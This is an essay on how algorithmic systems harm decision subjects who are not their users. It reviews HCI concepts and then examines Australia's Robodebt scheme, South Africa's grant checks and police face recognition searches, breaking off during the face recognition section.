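# People Affected by Algorithms They Do Not Use: Documented Harms and What They Imply for Interaction Design

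## Who is affected besides the user

An algorithmic system is software that scores, ranks, matches or decides, whether by fixed rules or by patterns learned from data. Its output often affects someone other than the person using it. For instance, a neighbour calls a child welfare office with a concern about a family, a program computes a risk score from public records, and a caseworker reads the score and decides whether to send an investigator. The caseworker is the user, but the decision affects the family, who may never learn that there was a score.

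Human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people work with computers and how to design systems for them, can help the caseworker in many ways. Its methods can establish whether she understood the number, how long she needed and where the screen design caused her difficulty. It is much less clear how HCI can help the family, and some of the field's own researchers have long complained about this. The family members are *decision subjects*, people about whom a system produces a score, match or decision, whether or not they ever use it. The *deployer* is the agency that uses the tool and answers for its decisions.

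### The loop and the person in it

HCI's basic model is a loop, which *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) breaks into three steps. The user gives the system input, the system executes something, and it then produces an output, which the user assesses before deciding what to do next. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist whose vocabulary the field still uses, identified two difficulties in this loop. The Gulf of Execution is the gap between what a user wants and knowing what to type or press to get it. The Gulf of Evaluation is the gap between what the system displays and an understanding of the state it is in. The caseworker crosses the first by pulling up a score for the right household, and the second by working out whether a high score means a child is in danger now or only that the household has a long history with public agencies.

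The family does not fit easily into this loop. Its records are part of the input, but it did not enter them, and the caseworker assesses the result against the caseworker's own goals. A designer could close both gulfs completely without helping the family, and could leave it worse off if a bad score becomes easier to act on.

Definitions of usability also focus on the user and the machine. *Usability in the Larger Reality* (2019) quotes one by Butler, the "effectiveness of interaction between human operators and their machines", and objects that the organisation assigns the tasks. A test of how well people perform those tasks therefore helps to define the operator's role as well as measuring performance in it. If the caseworker's job is to process forty referrals a day, a tool that lets her process forty-five will do well in the test.

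Generative AI has changed the input step, because users now describe the outcome they want instead of invoking operations one by one. Terry and his co-authors, most of them at Google, revise Norman's scheme to reflect this change. They propose three kinds of "interactive alignment" and illustrate them with a user who asks a coding assistant for a to-do app. *Specification alignment* is agreement on what to make. For example, the assistant replies that it will write the app in JavaScript and HTML, with functions for adding and deleting items. *Process alignment* is agreement on how to make it, such as which code libraries to use. *Evaluation alignment* means helping the user check and understand the result, for instance by running the code in a sandbox or adding comments.

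Terry and colleagues deliberately limit their framework to "end-users directly interacting with an AI to accomplish a specific goal", while noting that alignment could also be considered from the perspective of system creators or society at large. The framework's three terms are still useful for examining the child welfare score. The caseworker asked for a risk estimate and got one. Perhaps she can also see which records went into it. But she cannot test the estimate in a sandbox, because whether it was right will become clear only months later, if ever. The family could tell her today if a record belongs to a different household, but they are not part of the interaction.

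### Indirect stakeholders, non-users, usees

Value sensitive design was an early attempt to make designers consider people who are affected by a technology but do not use it. Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2006) described it in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* as a way of accounting for human values throughout the design process, through conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. One of its basic steps is to identify the people a technology might reasonably affect and sort them into two groups. A University of Washington *Glossary* of the method's terms defines *direct stakeholders* as those who interact with the technology and *indirect stakeholders* as those who are affected by it without interacting with it. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) listed fourteen methods in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, starting with this analysis.

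The line between direct and indirect stakeholders is not firm. *Value sensitive design*, a short guide from the Public Sphere Project, also counts anyone who interacts with the technology's output as a direct stakeholder. By that definition, a man who opens a computer-generated demand for money is a direct stakeholder, while the family that never hears of its score is an indirect one. A person's category can therefore depend on whether anyone told them about the output. "Decision subject" covers both groups, so it is the better term for people whom a system judges.

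In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) borrow a different distinction from organisation studies. A system clearly and directly affects its *primary* stakeholders, while *secondary* stakeholders, such as people whose online posts became training data, have a less clear relation to it. Parents scored by a child welfare algorithm are primary in this sense, although value sensitive design would usually call them indirect. There is also a practical problem of scale. Designers usually include stakeholders by meeting a small group or a few representatives, but for a system open to the general public, Ajmani and colleagues ask, "is everyone a stakeholder?" If everyone is, a list of stakeholders gives a designer little help in deciding whose complaint to address first.

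A separate line of research started from people who do not use a technology at all. In 2003, the sociologist Sally Wyatt sorted them by whether their non-use was voluntary and whether they had used the technology before. *Addicts without Substance?* (2020), a study of people whose government had shut off Facebook, describes the four resulting types. Resisters never used the technology and don't want to. Rejecters used it and gave it up. The excluded never had it and could not get it, and the expelled had it until somebody took it away.

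In *Beyond The User* (2009), Satchell and Dourish complained that HCI had always taken some interest in non-users but generally regarded them as potential users who had not yet adopted the technology. They call this kind of non-use lagging adoption and add five others: active resistance, disenchantment, disenfranchisement, displacement (somebody else operates the telephone on your behalf) and disinterest. Their evidence, as they acknowledge, is a set of illustrations from projects with other purposes, but one shows how a designer can apply the idea. Researchers planning a public screen for an Australian inner-city development found residents who did not want it because they valued the anonymity of the city. These residents would have liked the display to switch off as they walked past. The prototype was designed to suit them too. It showed a cityscape that passers-by could take for decoration,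 in which the colour of the sky stood for air quality and the clouds for ultraviolet levels.

This research has limited relevance to the family with the score, because it focuses on choice and its samples tend to consist of people who have some. In *Methods for Generating Typologies of Non/use*, Saxena, Skeba and colleagues (2020) asked 516 people nine yes-or-no questions about Facebook. The answers to seven of them fell into 50 different combinations, which is a good argument against simply dividing people into users and non-users. But one of the two questions the researchers dropped was whether the respondent had never had an account, and nobody had said yes to it. Baumer, Burrell and colleagues (2015) likewise reported in *On the Importance and Implications of Studying Technology Non-Use* that the papers and discussion at a 2014 workshop on non-use focused much more on deliberate than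 on involuntary non-use.

That workshop encountered a harder case in Girls Around Me, a phone app that combined data from Foursquare and Facebook to show its user the names, photographs and relationship status of women nearby. The women were hard to classify as users or non-users, because they had accounts on the services that supplied the data but were not using the app. In *Usees*, Baumer (2015) supplied the word "usee" for people whom neither "user" nor "non-user" fits well. Two years later, in *Post-Userism*, Baumer and Brubaker cited that paper as an example of relations with computers that most people would not call use.

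*Post-Userism* is the most thorough statement of the complaint. It quotes a software standard that defines a user as someone who "benefits from a system during its utilization", which excludes a person the system wrongly accuses. It also gives two examples of how the vocabulary shapes the product. Someone who appears in a photograph on a social network can untag it, comment on it or ask for its removal, but only by opening an account and so becoming a user. The second example is a 2013 study by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up more advertisements hinting at an arrest record. The advertiser is a user of the system, and arguably so is an employer who searches for an applicant's name, but the applicant is not. Baumer and Brubaker suggest that designers at least represent such people in the design process, even where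 the finished interface has no place for them. They acknowledge that this helps to frame a problem but won't necessarily solve it.

### Judged, passing by, or shut out

"People other than users" lumps together positions that call for quite different remedies, and the literature above slides between them.

Some people are affected because an institution acts on a system's output about them individually. They need to know that this happened and why, and they need a way to object.

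Others are affected in passing. *Addressing Adjacent Actor Privacy*, a design study of smart home cameras, mentions guests, neighbours, domestic workers and passers-by, who all lack the owner's control, awareness and benefit. *The Witness Experience Inventory*, by Uhde, Dreyer and Hassenzahl, offers a tool for studying how one person's use of a device affects the "witnesses" around them in a café or on a train. Pointing a camera elsewhere or having it record less would help a passer-by. An appeals procedure would not, because there is no decision to appeal. A cleaner whom a householder watches on purpose is closer to being judged. People outside a conversation with an AI assistant can be affected in passing or judged, depending on what the user asks for.

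Some people refuse a technology or cannot get it. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) criticises city governments that build apps for reporting local problems and then refine them with existing users. This user-centred process appears to serve every resident, but the tests never include people who can't afford an internet connection. They need another way to report problems, such as a telephone line or a staffed counter.

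One person can be in two of these positions at once. The worst combination is probably to be both judged and shut out, as when a claimant without internet access can appeal only through a website. People whom a system judges may also be unable to refuse it. A person can delete a social media account but cannot opt out of a score that a public agency computes from its own files.

### Kinds of harm

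*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) is the most useful inventory of what can happen to all these people. A sociotechnical harm comes from a technical system and the social arrangements around it acting together. The team searched a large index of computing literature for terms such as "algorithmic harm" and found 85 articles. They added 125 sources from citations and from organisations' publications, then excluded 38, leaving 172. Two researchers recorded every description of harm, and the team repeatedly grouped the descriptions until five classes remained.

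*Representational harms* are harms in how a system depicts or labels a group. The arrest advertisements are a standard example. *Allocative harms* are losses of money, work, care or another good, as when a system wrongly denies somebody welfare benefits or a mortgage. *Quality-of-service harms* occur when a product works worse for some groups. In one study, speech recognition systems got 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. *Interpersonal harms* arise in relations between people. In one case, a woman had recently left a controlling partner, and her car's air conditioning kept failing as she drove. Customer support discovered that a second person was connected to the car through its app. *Societal harms* build up across institutions, for example when automated accounts fake a consensus and sway an election.

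The five classes sort harms by kind, not by the harmed person's relationship to the system. Shelby and colleagues tie quality-of-service harm to direct interaction with a failing system, so it falls on users. The other four can reach people who have never seen the product. This may explain part of the imbalance in practice, since a company that tests with its users is more likely to find the speech recognition problem than the mortgage problem. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy reflects academic papers with a largely Eurocentric outlook and leaves out what community groups have documented on their own. They also warn that a ready-made list can stop people from imagining harms that are missing from it. They coded about 80 percent of the articles under more than one kind of harm, so the classes overlap.

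### Two ways of being wrong

Systems that flag people make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a person wrongly flagged, matched or scored as high risk. A *false negative* is a person the system should have flagged but didn't. A hypothetical example shows why a system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its effects on people. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 families, and in 200 of them a child is in danger. The tool flags 80 percent of those 200 families and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

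| | Child in danger | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 (false positives) | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The tool is right about 9,470 families, an accuracy of 94.7 percent, but three in four of the families it flags (490 of 650) have nothing to find. Danger is rare, so even a small error rate among the many safe families produces more false flags than correct ones. (A tool that flagged nobody would be 98 percent accurate.) Accuracy also counts every error equally, however much harm it does. The false positives put 490 families through an investigation. The false negatives harm children in 40 other families, who aren't users either, so the people affected do not all want the same thing from the tool. Making it more cautious about flagging spares some families an investigation but misses more children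 in danger.

The table is invented, but false positives have also harmed real people. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot alleged shoplifters, and bad matches led to confrontations with customers, bans from stores and the search of an eleven-year-old girl. In such a store, the system's user is whoever receives the alert.

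Filling in the columns of such a table also requires knowing the truth. Usually the data hold only a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the truth, such as arrests in place of crimes. A system that is accurate about the proxy can therefore still be wrong about the person.

### The claim, and a reason to doubt it

Studies of users measure what users experience, and an accuracy figure averages over everyone without measuring how badly an error harms the person it affects. A system can therefore be accurate and satisfy its users while seriously harming decision subjects. If cases confirm this, the people who design and evaluate these systems have to account for decision subjects in what the system tells them, how it lets them object, and what the evaluation measures.

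The first half of the claim seems hard to deny, and the table nearly proves it. The "have to" at the end is more contestable. Perhaps policy and law are at fault in the well-known disasters, and the interface matters little. A welfare office ordered to cut its rolls can do so with paper forms. If the rule behind a demand for money is unlawful, a clearer letter does not make the demand lawful. Shelby and colleagues write that technical fixes alone cannot remedy these harms. Designers' attention can even work against the people affected. Satchell and Dourish recall Philip Agre's analysis of a paper about tracking staff around a workplace, which treated privacy complaints as a threat to the project's success, to be handled by winning over the people who complained. Ajmani and colleagues describe a related practice, now called "participation washing", in which developers consult people without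 letting them change anything.

Design can affect whether people are able to use a legal right of appeal. The right reaches them as a letter, which may put the deadline on page two and give a telephone number that goes unanswered. Design also affects the caseworker, for whom disagreeing with a score might take one click or a page of written justification. How much design matters depends on the facts. The evidence would point to a larger role for design if people lost out under sound rules because they didn't understand the notice or couldn't get through the procedure. It would point to a smaller role if the harm continued despite every improvement to the letters and screens, and stopped only when a court or legislature stepped in.

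### Six questions for every case

1. Who operates the system? This means the person at the screen and also the deployer, which may have bought the tool from another company and know little about its workings.
2. Who is affected, and are they judged, passing by or shut out?
3. What do they learn? They might hear that the system exists, that somebody used it on them, or why it came out as it did, and many hear nothing.
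4. What can they do? *Recourse* is the ability to get a better decision in future by changing something within one's power, such as paying off a debt before applying for credit again; it has a mathematical treatment, which matters most for lending. *Contestability* is the ability to have a decision reviewed and reversed because it is wrong. The difference matters a great deal to a false positive, who has nothing to change and to whom advice on self-improvement is an insult. *Participation* is the involvement of affected people in deciding whether and how anyone builds and uses the system at all, and methods for it range from a single consultation to shared control.
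5. Who pays for errors? The price includes the lost benefit or the night in a cell, and also the months that somebody spends proving the mistake.
6. What did the evaluation measure? It may have been the operators' satisfaction, the time saved or agreement with past records. An evaluator who wants to know what happened to the people behind the scores usually has to go and find them.

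## Robodebt: debt letters to Australian benefit recipients

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients, many of whom owed nothing, under a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, ran the scheme. Its software compared two sets of records and did some division. It did not estimate how likely anyone was to commit fraud, which the welfare model that Amsterdam later tested was meant to do.

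A Royal Commission, the most powerful form of public inquiry in Australia, reported on the scheme in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the overview of the Commission's report, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) summarizes the chapters.

Unlike the family with the risk score, Robodebt's decision subjects had a website where they could check the figures and reply. DHS had in effect made them users of its debt software and given them work that its compliance officers used to do. Being users did not protect them, and the website's design was part of the problem.

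### From tax record to debt

DHS had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but it used to treat a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year, staff selected about 20,000 files with large discrepancies. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply exact pay details. DHS could raise a debt only after this review.

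Robodebt replaced most of this with an automated sequence:

1. The tax office gave DHS the pay that each employer had reported for a person over a financial year. Software compared it with the earnings that person had declared to Centrelink, fortnight by fortnight, while on benefit.
2. Where the two did not match, DHS sent a letter telling the person to go online and explain.
3. On the website the person could accept the employer's figure or enter different details and support them with documents.
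4. If the person did not answer, accepted the figure or could not prove another one, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment. Often that period was the whole year, because employers did not have to report exact dates.
5. Wherever this averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit, DHS treated the difference as an overpayment and claimed it back, usually with a 10 percent penalty that it called a recovery fee.

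DHS collected from current recipients by docking their payments. Former recipients had to agree to a repayment plan, and if they did not respond, they could face debt collectors or lose their tax refunds. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* also describes orders forbidding debtors to leave the country.

The scheme changed its name several times. Services Australia, formerly DHS, lists a manual version, the Online Compliance Intervention, Employment Income Confirmation, and Check and Update Past Income. In the manual version, which began in July 2015, staff processed cases using the same tax data. The website opened to a limited group in July 2016 and to everyone that September, when DHS began sending 20,000 letters a week. It had once reviewed that many files in a year. The original plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from the three financial years up to mid-2013,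 and the government later added five more years. The government stopped raising debts based only on averages in November 2019 and closed the scheme in June 2020.

### The averaging error

A simplified example shows how step 4 could affect someone who had reported everything correctly. Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights, she earns nothing and receives a benefit of 550 dollars a fortnight. The rules disregard the first 150 dollars of fortnightly earnings and reduce the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar above that.

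| Per fortnight, in dollars | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | 2,000 | 0 |
| Benefit paid | 0 | 550 |
| Earnings after averaging | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | 125 |
| Apparent overpayment | 0 | 425 |

Her employer reports 26,000 dollars for the year, which the software divides evenly across 26 fortnights. It therefore counts her as earning 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those when she had no job. Each of her 13 benefit payments then looks 425 dollars too high, which is half of the 850 dollars above the disregarded amount. The false debt is 5,525 dollars, or 6,077.50 dollars with the penalty.

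If she had earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight and drawn 125 dollars in benefit, averaging would have shown no discrepancy. Averaged income is a good proxy for fortnightly earnings only when pay is steady. The Social Security Act based entitlement on actual fortnightly income because the benefit was supposed to help people in the weeks when they earned little. Irregular earnings were therefore normal among the people DHS was checking.

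DHS staff had seldom used averaging before, and then usually when the recipient agreed that it matched their actual earnings. DHS also had evidence that averaging worked badly without this check. According to the Attorney-General's Department, a 2014 DHS analysis found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from manually calculated ones.

### What the recipient saw

DHS sent the first letter to whatever postal address or online government account it had on file. The earnings in question could be five years old, so many former recipients had moved or no longer looked at the account. In two pilots in 2015, covering 2,600 people, about 60 percent did not respond. If a person never saw the letter, DHS by default calculated a debt from their averaged income, and some first heard of the debt from a debt collector.

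The letters gave no telephone number for the compliance division. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, DHS employees deliberately left it out, on advice from "behavioural insights", so that people would have to reply online. Compliance officers also had instructions to direct recipients to the website. DHS thus used its knowledge of how recipients would behave to save on staff.

The wording of the letters caused further harm. The National Social Security Rights Network, a group of community legal services, told a Senate inquiry that the first version asked people to go online to "confirm" their tax office information. The network said this information was generally correct. Some people therefore confirmed it, while others saw no reason to worry and did not reply, but both responses led to income averaging.

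The woman in the example would have seen her employer's name and a yearly total of 26,000 dollars, both correct. Nothing on the screen showed that agreeing would produce a debt. Norman's Gulf of Evaluation was very wide here, since she could read every figure correctly and still not know what the system would do with them.

People who disagreed needed proof, which usually meant payslips. DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for six months, but the department was now asking about work done years earlier. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on welfare. The website sometimes deleted earnings that people had declared, or counted one job twice because the employer's name appeared in two versions. Uploads failed, the whole site went down at times, and DHS's compliance officers also struggled with it.

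Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that people often could not resolve debt issues at a Centrelink office or by telephone. It also cites evidence that Centrelink refused to review debts without bank statements or payslips.

Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. Previously, DHS had to establish that a debt existed, and it had legal powers to obtain pay records from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to show that there was no debt, but they could only ask employers for the records. Failure to produce evidence counted as grounds for the debt. DHS already held some of this evidence. According to extracts that Self Employed Australia published, a Centrelink worker told a journalist in January 2017 that staff were not allowed to check the automated results against documents a recipient or employer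 had supplied earlier.

The debt notice did not explain how DHS had calculated the amount. Recipients could ask a tribunal to review the debt, but they first had to work out what had happened, and the DHS paperwork made that almost impossible. Even people who did owe money could not find out how much or why.

DHS made some provision for recipients it regarded as vulnerable. If their file carried a current marker, they could receive a different letter and a staff member's help with the review. During at least part of the scheme, a past marker did not count, even if the debt dated from the period it covered, and Community Legal Centres Australia reports that markers often lapsed. Officials decided that two existing markers, for released prisoners and for people with heavy caring duties, were irrelevant to debt reviews. DHS learned in September 2015 that one man suffered from anxiety and depression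 and had reported suicidal thoughts, but his record carried no marker. He later died by suicide.

### Who was asked, and who gave warning

DHS consulted no outside group with an interest in welfare before it launched the scheme, and it did not properly consult its own frontline staff. Nobody had tested the website's screens with users. DHS had scheduled that testing for 2017, after the national launch.

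A few sessions with people in irregular work would probably have exposed the "confirm" problem. They are less likely to have stopped the scheme, which went ahead even though many people found its flaws. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) mentions Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the DHS compliance branch, who had reservations in 2014 about putting the proposal forward untested. Late that year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. DHS officials then removed the wording about averaging from the draft brief for the minister, and the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 included an assurance that the government would not change how it assessed income.

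A draft brief for the head of DHS included the pilot results, in which 60 percent of recipients did not respond, but a general manager stopped the brief. In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor and the compliance help desk that the process did not gather the information needed to calculate a debt. She then raised the matter with her directors and, in January 2017, with the department's head, Kathryn Campbell. The Royal Commission found that Campbell did not engage with her concerns. When the Centrelink worker's allegations reached Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, he dictated a reply for the journalist in under 15 minutes that did not address the incorrect debts.

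By then the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, had written to Tudge about the false debts, the penalty and the demand for old records. He acted on some of the practical problems but did not change the averaging or the reversed burden of proof.

DHS's performance measures made these problems easier to ignore. Managers judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved. DHS also announced that about 80 percent of the first letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the remaining 20 percent an error rate, which the department denied. Some people in that 20 percent had managed to show that they owed nothing, but the dispute overlooked those who also owed nothing and had not managed to show it. DHS counted them in the 80 percent, as successes. By its own figures, 99,404 people had debts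 based on averaged income by late January 2017, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

### What it cost, and who paid

The number of people affected depends on who is counted. The government eventually refunded 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts worth 1.751 billion dollars. Bill Shorten, then the minister responsible for government services, put the number of victims at 433,000, as The New Daily (2023) reported. RNZ (2023), New Zealand's public broadcaster, put the number at more than half a million. It also reported that people took out loans, sold their cars or used up savings to pay money they had been told was due within weeks.

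Two mothers told the Royal Commission about their sons, who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme. The commission knew of another death that appeared to have followed a discrepancy letter, and was confident that there were more. Services Australia could not say how many, and the commission accepted that a reliable figure would be hard to collect. A worker who had taken calls from recipients told the commission about hearing suicide attempts over the telephone and later being diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

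The government also lost money. It had budgeted for savings of 4.77 billion dollars between 2014 and 2022, but the scheme saved only about 406 million. It cost about 971 million to build, run and unwind, leaving a net loss of 565 million.

Refunds began after recipients filed a class action in November 2019. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told ministers in May 2020 that they were bound to lose on the central claim, and the government settled that November, on the day the trial was due to start. The settlement added 112 million dollars in compensation to the refunds. After the Royal Commission revealed how much officials knew, members of the class action sought more compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million dollars. The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, had not favoured a separate compensation scheme. According to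 SBS, she thought it would be too complex to set up and that the government should raise benefit rates instead.

Few officials have faced formal consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading DSS officers in 2015 and the other by misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The Anti-Corruption Commission referred neither for prosecution because key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal trial.

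### Recommendations about design

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes several recommendations about how government designs and tests its dealings with recipients. It recommends that Services Australia design its processes with "a primary emphasis on the recipients it is meant to serve", including plain explanations, a choice between online, telephone and personal contact, and allowance for people who lack technology or live in remote places (Recommendation 10.1). It also recommends that the agency record which vulnerable groups a compliance program might affect and how it will deal with them, and consult advocacy bodies while designing the program (11.4). Recommendation 23.3 is for specific testing to keep recipients at the forefront of each new initiative.

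The other two recommendations cover automation throughout government. Recommendation 17.1 is for a consistent legal framework, with a clear route to review for people affected by automated decisions, plain-language descriptions on departmental websites, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts. Recommendation 17.2 is for a body to audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and "client usability". The last item is unusual because an outside auditor would examine recipients' experience of a system.

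The government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (November 2024) lists 10.1 as implemented and 11.4, 17.1 and 17.2 as ongoing. In a ministerial release from about the same time, the Department of Social Services' *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage*, Services Australia counts 25 of the 26 recommendations it was leading as implemented and names data-matching governance as the only exception. If 11.4 and 23.3 are among the 26, as their wording suggests, the agency regarded both as implemented, which is hard to reconcile with the update's listing of 11.4 as ongoing. Eleven of the 25 were still awaiting final assurance from an independent body, which may partly explain the difference.

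It is also unclear how much "implemented" means for a recommendation like 10.1. In its response, the government promises to gather evidence of recipients' needs before it changes a service. This is a good change of procedure, but it does not show whether people now understand their letters. The wording of 17.1 and 17.2 is weaker because the government need only "consider" a law or an auditor, which it can do without creating either. Yet these two recommendations would give recipients and outside experts the most grounds for holding a department to account. Reforms aimed at officials have gone further. By March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission had reported that changes to the budget process and to the way agencies answer the Ombudsman were in place, and it saw no need to recommend anything more.

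### Would a better letter have helped?

One objection to treating Robodebt as a design failure is that the scheme was unlawful. In the Amato case in November 2019, the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Rewording the debt letter could not have made the scheme lawful. DHS also could not easily have written a more helpful letter without undermining its business case, because the predicted savings depended on people using a website instead of dealing with staff.

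The scheme's later history gives this objection considerable support, because DHS improved the interaction. After the bad press of early 2017, it suspended averaging for unanswered or unfinished reviews until August and added a manual step before staff could average anyone's income. It also hired large numbers of temporary workers to take calls. Under the revised version, about 48 percent of people who got a first letter ended up without a debt, compared with roughly 20 percent before. The comparison is rough because DHS had changed several things at once and was reviewing different people. Yet between 52 and 66 percent of debts in the later years were still based on averaging. According to the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission, there were 681,292 reviews in the phase that began in early 2017, and most of the people the scheme targeted were targeted after that point.

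The improvements may have helped the scheme survive, because it was easier to defend when critics focused on its website rather than on how it calculated debts. In his April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised many practical faults but accepted, after officials had misled him, that the debts were accurate on the information available. Ministers and officials then cited the report for two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

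Individual appeals did not stop income averaging. From 2016 onwards, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside debts because an average could not prove what somebody had earned. DHS corrected those debts but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. When a recipient named Masterton brought the first Federal Court challenge, DHS recalculated her debt to zero in the hope of ending the case before a judge could rule on averaging. The Royal Commission concluded that "the availability of individual recourse to review could make no impression" on a failure of this scale. Appeals helped the few people who made them, but each success removed a case that might have ended averaging for everyone.

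Still, the letter affected how many people the rule hurt. DHS averaged a person's income only if that person did not respond, agreed with the total or could not prove otherwise, and the letter and the website strongly influenced all three. The debt notice also helped hide the error by leaving out the calculation. If the notice had included it, the woman in the example and anyone she asked for help would have seen 1,000 dollars entered for fortnights when she had no job, and she could have made the right complaint. DHS might have ignored her, as it ignored the tribunal, but tens of thousands of people making the same complaint would have been much harder to ignore.

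On balance, Robodebt is stronger evidence for limiting what departments may automate than for improving interfaces. Recipients needed a notice they could understand, but they also needed someone with the power to halt the program when its flaw came to light. The staff and lawyers who found the flaw early did not have that power.

### South Africa: an unfair procedure written into the rules

A similar dispute over the procedure itself reached the courts in South Africa. The Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced during the pandemic in 2020, pays unemployed adults a small monthly sum, 370 rand since 2024. The social security agency checks applicants every month against government databases and their bank accounts. If more than 624 rand has come in, it refuses the grant for that month. Bank records are only a proxy for income, as averaged wages were in Australia, because money from a relative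 or a loan can look like income.

An Australian recipient had already spent the benefit when DHS demanded it back, whereas a South African applicant goes without the money from the start. The South African regulations also made it harder to object. People could apply only online and could not submit new evidence on appeal, so someone wrongly listed as employed had no way to show that the database was out of date.

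The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour, finding against the online-only application, the broad definition of income and the restrictions on appeals. The government sought leave to appeal. Whereas DHS in Australia had departed from a sound statute, the faults in South Africa were in the regulations themselves, so a judge had to decide whether it was lawful to offer people only a web form.

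## Face recognition arrests: when a search result becomes an accusation

A police face recognition search can make someone a suspect without any notice, and they may first hear of it from the officers who come to arrest them. Most Robodebt recipients, by contrast, got a letter before the government took their money. The user is a detective or analyst trying to identify a person in a photograph. The decision subjects are all the people whose pictures the software searches, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with the crime. In Florida, the Pinellas County sheriff runs a system called FACES for at least 196 agencies. In 2022 it held over 38.5 million images, including driver's licence photographs.

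These figures come from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its co-counsel filed for Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman arrested over a crime committed 300 miles from his home. The complaint gives only Dillon's side of the case, but its description of how a face recognition search works is standard.

### How a search produces a name

A search starts with a *probe image*, a picture of the unknown person, often a still from a security camera. Software finds the face and converts it into a *template*, a set of numbers that encodes its features. It compares this template with those of the photographs in the *gallery*, the collection being searched, and gives each photograph a similarity score. It then produces a list of candidates ranked by score, sometimes dozens or hundreds of them. An officer or analyst looks through the list and may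 choose one.

The score measures how close two templates are. Some systems show it as a percentage, so a score of 93 percent can be misread as a 93 percent chance that the two photographs show the same person. At most one person on the list can be the person in the probe image. If that person is not in the gallery, the list still has a top-ranked candidate, but everyone on it is the wrong person.

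### A hundred look-alikes

Suppose a gallery holds 10 million people, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. One search compares a photo with all 10 million, so it wrongly matches 100 innocent people on average. If the culprit is in the gallery and the software finds them, 1 person in 101 on the list is guilty. If there is an even chance that the culprit is in the gallery, the figure drops to about 1 in 200. This is the same problem as with the 10,000 screened families, but much worse, because a search looks for one person among millions.

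Better software helps a great deal. At a false match rate of 1 in 10 million, the same search returns one innocent look-alike on average. But if there is an even chance that the culprit is in the gallery, about two in three of the names returned over many searches would still be wrong, and a list of one name probably looks more convincing than a list of 100. Larger galleries also counteract the improvement, since every additional billion faces would add another 100 look-alikes even at that lower error rate.

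These calculations treat everyone above the threshold alike. In practice, the top candidate is more likely than the average one to be the culprit, though how much more likely depends partly on whether the culprit is in the gallery, which the officer does not know. An officer can also rule out people of the wrong age or build. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, estimated in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time if police used it by itself. Lawyers for Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested that January, cited the estimate in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024).

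A single false match rate also does not show differences between groups. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a study of these differences in 189 algorithms submitted by developers, using mugshots and photographs from visa, immigration and border records. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. In the US mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and also raised for Black and Asian people, and they were generally higher for women than for men. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed little or no difference when searching a gallery of photographs.

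If a gallery includes a million members of one group, a search for a suspect from that group would wrongly match about 10 of them at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 100 at a rate of 1 in 10,000. The 2019 rates are too old to describe the software that departments use now. They are also a poor guide to accuracy on the blurred stills that detectives often have to work with.

### A line-up built from the search

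After a search, police often show a witness a photo line-up that places the candidate among "fillers", people known to be innocent. An identification from this line-up is not a second, independent piece of evidence, though it looks like one.

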